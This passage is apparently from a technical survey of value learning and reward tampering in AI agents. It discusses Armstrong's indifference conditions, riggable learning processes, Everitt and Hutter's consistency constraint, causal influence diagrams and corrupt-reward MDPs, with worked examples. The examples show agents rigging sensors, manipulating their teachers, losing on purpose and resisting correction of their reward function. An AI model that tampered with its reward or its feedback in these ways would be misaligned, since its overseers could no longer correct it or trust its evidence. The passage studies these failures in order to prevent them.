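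If an agent's joint distribution is wrong, the agent can have no incentive to tamper with its evidence and still be misled by it. Suppose a robot learns its owner's wishes from a screen, and its distribution assumes that the screen always shows the owner's wish and that typing has no effect. The robot then expects to gain nothing from typing, but if it brushes against the keys it will believe whatever appears. *Value learners & wireheading* deliberately proposes something similar, a model of value updates that leaves out the agent's influence on them. The post says that this model need not be right, only exist, and calls the idea "a sort of weird doublethink". It also offers a test for designs that learn from people, which asks whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. Everitt and Hutter instead restrict which actions the agent may choose,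 using a constraint defined in terms of its beliefs.

### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong approaches the same problem from the agent's side, asking what condition its beliefs must meet for it to have no reason to manipulate the people who teach it. He points out that an agent that learns by asking questions can manipulate people without forging anything. It can choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or word the question to get the answer that suits it.

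His second version of the cake problem uses the right weights, but the agent has worked out in advance that if it asks, the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, because the agent will make one cake. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 1/2 each and causing three deaths is worth 1.5, so it stays ignorant and causes the deaths. If its options were three cakes or one death, it would seek out the answer.

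A Bayesian agent cannot behave like this about ordinary facts, because if it knew what it was going to learn, it would already believe it. Armstrong asks for the same of values, in a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function *u* and every action *a*,

E[P(u is right | a)] = P(u is right)

This condition rules out the second cake problem, where asking is certain to raise the probability of the cake function from 1/2 to 1. It still allows the agent to learn, as long as the expected probability after the answer equals the probability before it.

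Armstrong then shows that the condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of an easy product or one of a hard product, and will find out which is which before it acts. Without advice it makes three of the easy product, which is worth 1.5 because each utility function has probability 1/2. If a reliable source is going to tell it that the right function is the one for the hard product, it will make a single item, worth 1, so it would rather not hear this. The advice still satisfies the condition, because the case is symmetrical between cake and death and the expected probability of each stays at 1/2. But it changes the link between the right function and another fact about the world, namely which product is hard to make.

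Armstrong's stronger condition applies the equation given any fact *h*:

E[P(u is right | h, a)] = P(u is right | h)

Given that death is easy, the advice would rule out the death function. The agent must therefore already treat that function as wrong, whether or not it hears the advice, so it gains nothing by avoiding the advice. The joint distribution described above satisfies this condition for facts that the agent can't affect, because learning such a fact only reweights the pairs of environments and utility functions, and the earlier cancellation still holds with the new weights.

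The condition cannot hold for every fact. Suppose the screen shows "dishes". A robot that only read the screen should be certain of the dishes function, but a robot that typed the word itself should stay at 1/2, so the probability has to depend on the robot's action. Armstrong suspects that the condition may be too strong to be useful and that the set of facts may need restricting. He also says it isn't clear how to design an agent that satisfies it.

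He therefore offers a cruder alternative that gives up probabilities over utility functions. The agent maximises one function *u* until it receives a signal to change to another function *v*. At that point its score becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

plus a constant from earlier changes. The signal has to pass through a random event with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the last term has a meaning. Suppose the robot expects 1 from washing the dishes and then gets a signal to polish the silver, from which it expects 0.2. Its expected score after the change is 0.2 − 0.2 + 1 = 1, the same as before, so it has no reason to resist the signal or to cause it.

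Armstrong proves that such an agent maximises *u* before the change and *v* after it. But before the change, the agent doesn't care about *v* and will give up any amount of it for a tiny gain in *u*. The robot would use up the last of the silver polish to make one plate slightly shinier, even if it knew its owner was about to ask for the silver. Armstrong accepts this as a requirement of indifference. He also notes the objections that the agent might not maintain the mechanism that updates its values, or might build other agents without one.

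### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) returns to agents that assign probabilities to utility functions. Its "reward functions" score complete histories, so they are utility functions in Dewey's sense. Its "learning process" is a rule that gives each function a probability after each complete history, as P₂ does.

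They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the environment fixes the probabilities of the utility functions and the agent only finds out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a distribution η(U | q), which gives the probability of each function in each environment, such that

P₂(U | history) = Σ_q η(U | q) × P(q | history)

This is the joint distribution from the correction to Dewey's footnote, with w(q, U) equal to the prior probability of *q* times η(U | q).

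A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change what it expects to learn. The agent's expectation under a plan is an average utility function. It is calculated by averaging the utility functions, weighted by their probabilities after each complete history, and then averaging the results over the histories the plan could produce. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history, every plan gives the same average function.

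In the running example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, and chooses whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker function always gives 10 and the doctor function always gives 1. How the child's learning is classified depends on what the child believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | If it asks its mother | If it asks its father | Learning process |
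|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the middle row, the child can't change the odds, but its choice of which parent to ask still matters in the worlds where they disagree. Suppose a distribution η existed, and consider the world where the mother favours banking and the father medicine. After the mother says "banker", this world is still possible and the child is certain of the banker function, so η must give that function probability 1 there. If the child instead asks the father and he says "doctor", the same reasoning requires η to give the doctor function probability 1 in that world. These requirements contradict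 each other, so no such η exists and the process is influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example that being unriggable is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white (heads) or black (tails), and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the reward, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The goal is a white win half the time with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still takes the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 would rule this out, because if the coin lands heads, the swap changes the probability of the "white wins" function from 1 to 0.

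### How far the theorem reaches

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, by the same cancellation that justifies Dewey's footnote. The paper's main theorem gives a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process with a new prior predicts the same observations and yields the same average utility function after every complete history. An agent's expected score depends only on that average, so the same plans are best under both processes.

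This sounds reassuring until one looks at how the theorem constructs the uninfluenceable process. For the child who thinks all four combinations equally likely, the new process assigns these functions to the four worlds:

| World | Utility function |
|---|---|
| Both parents favour banking | 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor |
| The parents disagree (two worlds) | 1/2 × banker + 1/2 × doctor |
| Both parents favour medicine | 3/2 × doctor − 1/2 × banker |

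If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in the first world or in one where the parents disagree. The average of the functions for those two worlds is exactly the banker function, as in the original process. However, nobody in the example wants the child to do badly by a doctor's standards.

In a variant where both parents write down their answers before the child chooses whom to ask, and the child then sees both answers, the construction needs twelve additional worlds in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. The agent's predictions stay correct because these impossible worlds cancel out.

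The theorem also applies to the chess player. Its process is unriggable, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which an optimal agent still swaps the reward and tries to lose. Being uninfluenceable therefore protects the designer only if the environments could exist and η assigns them the functions the designer meant. Neither condition can be checked mathematically. A process that always returns a bad function, such as "the camera shows a kitchen", is also uninfluenceable, and the robot that uses it will still stick a photograph over its lens.

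### Choices that lose under every function

Riggable learning can lead to an even stranger result. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both utility functions.

| Action | Banker function | Doctor function | Function the child then adopts | Score by that function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
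| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher under either utility function. The child asks its mother anyway, because it compares a score of 9 for asking her under one function with a score of 1 for asking him under the other. It gives up a point to make sure it ends up with the function that gives higher scores.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a plan if every possible outcome is worse, under all the candidate utility functions, than every possible outcome of some alternative. An unriggable process gives both plans the same average of the candidate functions, and the alternative scores higher under any such average.

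They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its utility functions would lead the best agent into such a loss. A relabelling replaces the functions with others but keeps the learning rule and all averages the same. In the proof, the relabelled functions all give one point more after action *b* than after action *a*. But the function the agent expects to learn after *a* gives 1 for *a*, and the function it expects to learn after *b* gives 0 for *b*, so the agent chooses *a*. A riggable process need not cause this loss with its original functions, so the theorem identifies a weakness in the learning rule and does not predict how a particular agent will behave.

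### Asking what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default plan, and in each environment the agent treats as correct whatever reward function the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that plan. For example, suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If someone wrote the function an hour ago, the instruction is uninfluenceable. If the function will go into the envelope in an hour, the agent can write it itself. The instruction becomes uninfluenceable again if it refers to the function that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from doing so about the note that would have been there.

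They tested this in a small grid with Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm. The agent can collect money, worth 10 under the banker function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function. The father is nearer than the mother, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent asks neither parent, it gives each function a probability of 1/2. The default plan is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table lists the value of the best plan for each agent.

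| What the agent knows | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
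| The parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent knows what its mother will say but makes the trip anyway, because only a history containing her answer makes the banker function certain. In the second row, it avoids asking for the opposite reason. Both agents knew how the learning process worked and the probability of each combination of answers, so the experiment illustrates the definitions but doesn't test whether a system could discover such tricks by itself.

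With this repair, the designer's difficulty becomes choosing the default plan. The ordinary agent in the third row goes wrong only because the default makes the mother's word the one that counts. Its behaviour would have been correct if the default had been to walk to the father. The repaired agent must also predict accurately what would have happened under a plan it doesn't follow.

A more serious cost, Armstrong and colleagues concede, is that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs "will almost certainly be riggable". A designer who wants an unriggable process must specify much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This brings back some of the difficulty value learning was meant to remove. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

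All of this assumes that the agent is trying to discover a right utility function that stays fixed whatever the agent does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption and lets a person's reward function change over time. It calls the reward uninfluenceable if, under every policy, the function develops with the same probabilities as it would if the agent did nothing. The agent has an incentive to influence the person towards a particular function if that function is the most likely one at the end under any optimal policy, but not when the person's preferences develop naturally. An agent can have such incentives whichever one of the person's reward functions it optimises, including the one they started with.

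The word "uninfluenceable" thus describes the agent's learning process in the 2020 paper and the person in the 2024 paper. A robot that talks its owner out of caring about the silver, then correctly reports that the owner wants clean dishes, has an accurate learning process at every step, but it has changed the answer it was supposed to learn. It cannot use the joint distribution that repairs Dewey's footnote, because the owner's preferences now depend on the robot's plan.

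## Value reinforcement learning and the consistency constraint

Dewey's rule leaves the designer to decide what counts as evidence about the right utility function. Everitt and Hutter use the reward signal. In value reinforcement learning, their 2016 proposal, the agent treats each reward as evidence of how highly the right utility function scores the current state, and it tries to reach states that this function scores highly. People can still steer the agent by rewarding it when they are satisfied, as they would an ordinary reinforcement learner, and nobody has to write the utility function in advance. The utility functions score states of the world rather than histories. To keep the mathematics simple, the agent acts once and receives one reward.

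The agent's action *a* leads to a state *s*. The principal, a person or program that judges the result, gives this state a true reward. The agent's sensor then applies a corruption function C_s to the true reward, and the agent observes the resulting reward *r*. An uncorrupted sensor passes every reward on unchanged, while a sensor stuck at 1 turns every reward into 1. The sensor's condition is part of the state, so the agent can change it by acting.

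The agent has two beliefs. The first, B, is the predictive model of any reinforcement learner that plans. B(s | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward *r* there. The second, the utility belief W, gives each candidate utility function *u* a probability W(u) of being the right one. Since *u* gives each state exactly one score, W also implies a probability for each reward:

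W(r | s) = Σ_u W(u) × [u(s) = r]

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. When the agent observes *r* in state *s*, it discards every function that gives *s* a different score and rescales the rest:

W(u | s, r) = W(u) × [u(s) = r] ÷ W(r | s)

This is Bayes' rule for an agent that sees the true reward. Everitt and Hutter's agent sees only the observed reward and uses that in the rule instead, so it can mislead itself.

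### The unconstrained agent loses on purpose

The value of an action is the expected score of the resulting state, using the utility belief the agent will have after seeing the reward:

V(a) = Σ_s Σ_r B(s | a) × B(r | s) × [ Σ_u W(u | s, r) × u(s) ]

A reinforcement learner uses the same formula with *r* in place of the last bracket. Everitt and Hutter prove that the bracket equals *r*, because W(u | s, r) is zero for every function with u(s) ≠ r. Each score left in the sum is therefore *r*, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The agent will conclude that the state was worth whatever number the sensor produces.

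Their example is a chess player that can receive −1, 0 or 1. It can choose between a neutral position and a lost one, and it can also set its sensor however it likes. It considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Probability under W | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the right one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent loses with an honest sensor, its expected score is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. If it loses with the sensor stuck at 1, it is certain to observe 1. Only u₂ gives the lost position a 1, so the agent's belief in u₂ becomes (1/3) ÷ (1/3) = 1, and it is certain that its principal wanted it to lose. It therefore values this action at 1, u₂'s score for losing. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent loses on purpose and fixes the sensor at 1.

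The example also shows that the equality holds only when some candidate function could have produced the observed reward, a condition missing from the proof. If the agent rigs the sensor in the neutral position, it will observe 1 there, but neither function gives that position a 1. W(1 | s) is then zero, and applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. Everitt and Hutter value this action at 0, because both functions do, whereas a reinforcement learner would value it at 1. A reinforcement learner would therefore rig the sensor regardless of the board, but the value learner also has to lose, because it can believe the 1 only in a lost position.

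Everitt and Hutter expect the same problem when the evidence is not a number. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers what a person wants from what the person does, and in apprenticeship learning it asks the person what to do. Both agents may gain by altering what they see so that it suggests a goal that is easier to satisfy.

### Actions that keep the two beliefs consistent

In a given state, B predicts the observed reward and W predicts the true reward. An honest sensor reports the true reward, so Everitt and Hutter assume that B(r | s) = W(r | s) in every state where the sensor is honest. If the chess player loses with an honest sensor, B and W both assign probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. If the player loses with the sensor stuck at 1, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, but W still assigns it 1/3.

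They use this disagreement to restrict what the agent may do. An action *a* is consistency-preserving if

B(r | s) = W(r | s) for every reward *r* and every state *s* with B(s | a) > 0

The constrained agent picks the action with the highest V(a) among the consistency-preserving ones, and Everitt and Hutter assume there is at least one. Their condition only requires comparing two probabilities, and the designer doesn't have to foresee which limb movements might interfere with the agent's sensor. If they had required an honest sensor directly, someone would have to read the sensor's condition from the agent's internal representation of the state, which is hard if that representation is a neural network.

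The main theorem is that the observed reward drops out of the constrained agent's value function for any consistency-preserving action.

1. Rearrange the sums in V(a) so that the sum over rewards comes first: V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) × Σ_u [ Σ_r B(r | s) × W(u | s, r) ] × u(s).
2. The constraint allows W(r | s) to replace B(r | s) in the square bracket.
3. By Bayes' rule, W(r | s) × W(u | s, r) = W(u) × [u(s) = r], because the denominator cancels.
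4. Exactly one reward equals u(s), so adding over all rewards leaves W(u).
5. Therefore V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) × Σ_u W(u) × u(s).

Division by zero cannot occur here, because the constraint gives any reward with W(r | s) = 0 a B-probability of zero too.

The last line contains no *r*, so the agent ranks its permitted actions by the states they lead to, scored with its present belief about which function is right. It cannot gain by choosing an action for the evidence it will produce. Steps 2 to 4 show that its expected later belief in each function equals its present belief, which is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics applied in each state. The agent can still learn, and Everitt and Hutter compare it to a person who learns nothing about the milk by deciding to open the fridge but does learn by looking inside.

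For the chess player, the neutral position is worth 0 and an honest loss is worth −1/3, so it tries not to lose.

Everitt and Hutter explain why an agent that maximised the formula in the last line without the constraint would fail over several steps. If it always used the same W, it would never learn. If it updated W at each step, its goal would change each time, and it would have a reason to stop itself learning so that its later selves kept its present goal. The constrained agent avoids this conflict because V(a) already uses the belief the agent will have after the evidence arrives.

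### A mistake in the chess example

Everitt and Hutter say that two kinds of corrupted sensor also satisfy the constraint in this example. One is stuck at 0, and the other swaps 1 and −1 and leaves 0 alone. Their reason is that both preserve the relative likelihood of evidence for u₁ and u₂. This doesn't agree with their own definition:

| Position | Sensor | B for −1, 0, 1 | W for −1, 0, 1 | Permitted? |
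|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Honest, stuck at 0, or swapped | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Neutral | Stuck at 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | No |
| Lost | Honest | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | Yes |
| Lost | Stuck at 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |
| Lost | Swapped | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |
| Lost | Stuck at 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |

In the lost position, a sensor stuck at 0 produces a reward that neither utility function assigns to that position. The swapped sensor matters more, because the theorem would be false if the constraint permitted it. The agent would expect to observe 1 with probability 2/3 and would then believe u₂, so losing would be worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent would again lose on purpose. A swapped sensor satisfies the constraint in the lost position only if u₁ and u₂ are equally likely.

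The mistake is in the example and does not affect the definition or the theorem. With the forbidden actions removed, the agent still compares 0 with −1/3 and chooses the neutral position.

The table confirms that the constraint permits some corruption. In the neutral position the reading is 0 whether the sensor is honest, stuck at 0 or swapped, so the agent can break its sensor there without violating the constraint. In the published version, Everitt and Hutter concede that this is technically possible, but say that the agent has no incentive to do it and that doing it by accident is "typically implausible".

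### Where the utility belief comes from

The theorem requires a W that agrees with B wherever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest extracting it from B. The designer finds a few states in which the sensor is known to be accurate, perhaps by running the agent under supervision. In each of these states, the equation B(r | s) = Σ_u W(u) × [u(s) = r] must hold for every possible reward, and only W(u) is unknown. The designer solves these equations together by least squares, which finds the values that fit them most closely.

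The choice of states matters. For the chess player, losing with an honest sensor gives W(u₁) = 2/3 and W(u₂) = 1/3 immediately, whereas the neutral position gives no information because both functions score it 0. The number of trusted states must also be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards.

Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combines one of five inner states, meaning everything except the sensor, with one of four sensor settings: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The possible rewards are the whole numbers from −3 to 3. The ten candidate utility functions combine constants, sloping lines and sine waves, and simpler ones start with more weight. The agent can go straight to any state.

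The reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered W to high precision from two well-chosen honest states and then picked from its permitted actions, which under most parameter settings led only to states with honest sensors. Even the inverted sensor usually failed the consistency constraint, because it can pass only if W is symmetric about zero in that state, like the swapped sensor in the chess example.

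The test was easy for the method in that Everitt and Hutter constructed B from a prior over the same ten functions and a correct description of what each sensor setting does, so there was an exact W to recover. The experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't test an agent that learns B from experience, or one whose list of functions omits the right one. Everitt and Hutter list the effect of approximate consistency and the choice of utility functions as open questions. Another practical obstacle is that the method would need more than 140,000 trusted states for a million candidate functions and seven rewards.

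The designer could instead start from W and construct B, but this requires knowing how each state's sensor alters the reward. A designer who knew this could tell the agent to maximise expected true reward and wouldn't need the constraint.

Everitt and Hutter's third idea is to use universal priors for both beliefs, one over computable environments and one over computable utility functions. These priors might be consistent enough. They only touch on one difficulty, which is that the constraint must hold in every state an action could lead to, however unlikely. An agent with a universal prior gives some probability to nearly anything happening after any action, including an accident that jams its sensor, so it might have no permitted actions. They ask whether the constraint could hold on average over states instead, but they don't prove a version of the theorem for that case.

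### Utility functions that endorse the rigged signal

The theorem rules out an agent choosing its evidence to suit itself, but a utility function can still reward corruption directly. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a function that scores the inner state and applies the state's own corruption function to the result, which makes the utility equal to whatever the sensor shows. An agent that maximises this function will jam the sensor at the maximum, even though the function scores states of the world and the agent isn't mistaken about any of them.

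No reward can count against such a function, because it always predicts exactly what the sensor shows. Suppose the kitchen robot considers two functions. The dishes function scores the kitchen 0.6 and every other room 0, and the meter function returns whatever the meter displays. As before, the odds start at eight to one in favour of the dishes function, and an accurate meter leaves them unchanged. A universal prior over utility functions includes every computable function, so it includes the meter function, which accurate readings can never rule out.

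At first, the constraint keeps the robot out of the cupboard with the dial, because B predicts that the meter will show 1 there, but W gives that reading a probability of only 1/9. Suppose somebody accidentally puts the robot in the cupboard while the dial is at 1. The dishes function predicted 0, so the update rule discards it, and the meter function now has a probability of 1. If the robot acts again with this belief, B and W agree everywhere, so the constraint permits every action. The cupboard is worth 1 and the kitchen 0.6, so the robot stays in the cupboard.

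Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only utility functions that depend solely on the inner state. Such a function gives a neutral chess position the same score whether the sensor is accurate or stuck. When the agent averages over sensor settings, the setting drops out of the value function just as the reward did, so the agent has no reason to choose a corrupt sensor for its own sake. Any weighted average of these functions also does not depend on the sensor, so the remedy can be combined with the main theorem, and the constrained agent then values only the inner state.

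The remedy is hard to apply because choosing functions that ignore the sensor seems to require the designer to find the sensor in the agent's representation of the world. The constraint was attractive because it avoided that step. Everitt and Hutter relax the requirement by showing that if changing the sensor alone never changes a function's score by more than some small ε, the agent's value for an action changes by at most ε as well. They also describe a class of functions that might meet this condition. The state is a long string of bits, and the function applies one fixed rule to every block of *k* consecutive bits and adds up the results. A sensor that occupies only a few bits can then affect only a few terms. This approach requires that the agent's representation be laid out roughly like the real world and that the principal care about all parts of the world about equally, which excludes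 a principal who wants clean dishes in one particular kitchen.

They also suggest that functions like "whatever the sensor shows" may have so little prior weight that they cause no trouble. This seems optimistic for a prior that favours short programs, since such functions have very short descriptions.

Removing the meter function doesn't protect the robot from its accident in the cupboard either. The false reading would still rule out the dishes function, and the robot would have no candidates left.

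### What the theorem takes for granted

Everitt and Hutter justify treating the observed reward as the true one by assuming that the sensor reports the true reward unless the agent deliberately corrupts it. By the theorem, the agent has no incentive to corrupt the sensor, so the observed reward remains the true reward and learning from it is sound.

The argument settles whether the agent would gain from corrupting its evidence, but it does not address whether the agent could recognise corrupted evidence. If the kitchen robot's meter was faulty when it left the factory, or if somebody else tampers with it, the update rule still treats every reading as accurate, and a single false reading permanently eliminates the right utility function. Everitt and Hutter accept that the theorem does not rule out accidental corruption or interference by others, but they think sensor corruption is unlikely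 without a motive because it usually takes deliberate effort. This is plausible for an agent rewiring its own sensor but much less so for ordinary faults.

The restriction to one action also matters, because a real agent would update B and W after every reward and would have to keep them consistent as it learned. Suppose the owner tells the robot that it will be rewarded for polishing the silver. If B takes this into account and W learns only from rewards, the two beliefs disagree about a state where the meter is accurate, and the constraint rules out polishing the silver.

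### From one action to a whole history

In their 2018 report on history-based learners, Everitt and Hutter extend the constraint to agents that act many times. They split the agent into a planner and a reward predictor. The predictor learns a reward function from data people provide, such as numbers, demonstrations or comparisons between past events. The planner chooses actions and scores each plan using the predictor as it will be after receiving the data that the plan produces.

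This gives the planner a reason to tamper if the predictor is naive. In an imagined example, an AI runs a city and learns residents' preferences from a web form. The AI discovers that it can submit the form itself and approves all its own actions, and its submissions soon overwhelm the residents'.

The 2018 version of the constraint tests each policy. For every candidate reward function R, the predictor's current belief in R must equal the belief the planner expects the predictor to have later if the agent follows the policy. If the agent plans to flood the form with approval, the planner expects the predictor to become much more confident in a function that approves of everything, so the plan fails the test. The 2018 theorem requires the equality to hold given any sequence of actions and observations the policy might produce, much as the 2016 condition had to hold in every state. The agent's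 later belief then averages out to its current belief, as in steps 2 to 4 of the earlier proof.

They also define more carefully what the test removes, which is the *direct* incentive to corrupt data. An agent has this incentive if it assigns different values to two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities and differ only in the training data they generate. If the planner and the predictor are one Bayesian reasoner with a single belief, every policy passes the test automatically, for the same reason that a joint distribution fixes Dewey's footnote. The test is for designers who prefer to build the two parts separately, which is usually more practical.

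Everitt and Hutter worry that sometimes no useful policy will satisfy the constraint. Suppose the robot's planner has heard the owner ask for clean dishes and is certain that the screen will say "dishes", while the predictor learns only from the screen and gives each of two tasks a probability of 1/2. The planner expects that reading the screen will raise the predictor's belief in the dishes function from 1/2 to 1. Even an honest look at the screen therefore violates the constraint, and the robot may only take actions that teach the predictor nothing about the task. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief with the expected belief under a default policy. As with Armstrong's counterfactual repair, the designer then has to choose a good default.

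A simpler design scores every plan with the current predictor, ignoring future data. If the planner also ignores how new data will change its later choices, it has no direct incentive to corrupt the data. But it also can't use knowledge that the predictor lacks. For example, if it has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, it will still steal until somebody corrects the predictor.

This design can also fall into a loop. Suppose an action, as a side effect, inserts a record into the training data that gives that action the maximum reward. The agent does not aim to corrupt the data, but if it takes the action once for some other reason, the predictor will recommend taking it again, possibly forever. Everitt and Hutter call this an *indirect* incentive. Their defence is decoupled feedback, which tells the agent about the reward of states other than the one it is in, so that good data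 can contradict the false record. They add that one can always imagine a more destructive action that overwrites the good data too.

### The analysis of reward tampering

Everitt and Hutter mark their 2018 report as superseded by *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021), which they wrote with two colleagues. The later paper replaces most of the equations with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and with separate symbols for the agent's decisions and its rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions through that variable to a reward. Such a chain doesn't guarantee an incentive, because the effect along it might be zero.

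An agent can tamper with its reward by changing the reward function installed in it or by falsifying the information that function receives. An example of the first kind is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two tiles control whether rocks and diamonds earn +1 or −1, and the agent can flip these settings by standing on the tiles. The system's owner wants diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. If the agent walks past the owner, the settings become correct.

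| Agent | What it maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | Reward from whatever function is installed at the time | Sets both tiles to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, foreseeing changes | Today's function, knowing that later functions will guide its later choices | Avoids the person and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | Today's function, as if it would guide all later choices | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the person, and gathers diamonds after the correction |
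| Direct learner | The function the person intends, inferred from what the person provides | Goes to the person as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | The function that would be installed if it had followed a default plan of going to the person and staying there | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes to its function has the flaw Heinisch described, planning for opportunities it won't take, but this short-sightedness also lets people correct it. The agent that foresees changes protects its function from both accidents and its owner, so the better choice depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental changes or about being unable to correct the agent.

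One easily overlooked assumption behind the results for these agents is that the installed reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can inspect the function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The direct learner most closely resembles the value learner in the previous section. Under similar assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show that its only possible reason to influence the data people give it is to make the data more informative about the intended reward function. Designers would usually want this, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could also get more information by forcefully interrogating its owner.

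Like Dewey's value learner, the direct learner needs the designer to supply a likelihood, a rule for interpreting evidence. It can't learn this rule from experience because it never observes the true reward. One common choice assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. That rule doesn't apply sensibly to data the agent has tampered with, since such data need not look like a reasonable person's choices. A wrong rule can also make the agent treat a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual learner avoids the likelihood, but it may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default plan.

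In the second kind of tampering, the agent sees only a few tiles of the grid at a time and can add pictures of diamonds to its own view, as if it had taped them to its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed policy performs the task, a reward function of the whole history can always prevent this by giving reward only while the agent follows that policy. This resembles Dewey's construction that turns any agent into an observation-utility maximiser, and it has the same weakness, because a designer who already knows the policy could program it directly.

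Their more practical suggestion, which comes from Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. They identify a problem when the agent's model changes. One model might store 90 per cent confidence that the world is in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the numbers in a fixed order would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees such changes may try to preserve its old model, but one that ignores them has no reason to. Even then, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must at some point show whether the task is done.

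Everitt and colleagues conclude that at least one design removes the incentive for each kind of tampering they consider, and that many of these designs can be combined. They leave open how to specify a good reward function.

Removing the incentive also doesn't settle which data the agent should believe. Everitt and Hutter had already pointed this out in 2018 for the agent with a single Bayesian belief. If the agent's only data is a reward number, a truly valuable state and a state with a faulty sensor can produce identical evidence, and the agent may come to prefer the faulty one without trying to deceive itself.

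## The corrupt-reward decision process and its impossibility theorem

An agent with no incentive to corrupt its evidence can still receive false rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask how well any agent can do when this happens. They call the task of maximising true reward from possibly false reward data the reward corruption problem. It is harder than learning from a noisy signal because noise averages out over many observations, whereas a meter that falsely shows 1 on every visit to the cupboard will still average 1 after a thousand visits.

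The corrupt-reward MDP, or CRMDP, adds a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP. The MDP has finitely many states and actions, a transition rule, and a reward function R that gives each state *s* a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. C takes a state and a possible true reward for that state, and returns the reward the agent would observe there.

The agent observes C_s(R(s)), where C_s is the part of C that applies to state *s*. For the kitchen robot with the dial in the cupboard, the model looks like this:

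| Room | True reward | What C_s does | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.6 | Passes the true reward on | 0.6 |
| Hall | 0 | Passes the true reward on | 0 |
| Cupboard | 0 | Shows 1 whatever the true reward | 1 |

C also specifies what the meter would show in the cupboard if the cupboard were worth 0.6, though in this house it never is. Everitt and colleagues note that they could have defined the model with just a true and an observed reward for each state.

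In this model, the agent always knows which state it is in. The model therefore doesn't cover the robot that sticks a photograph over its camera, because that robot's information about its location is false too. Everitt and colleagues leave hidden states and false information about the state as open questions.

### A boat, a shower and a hijacked channel

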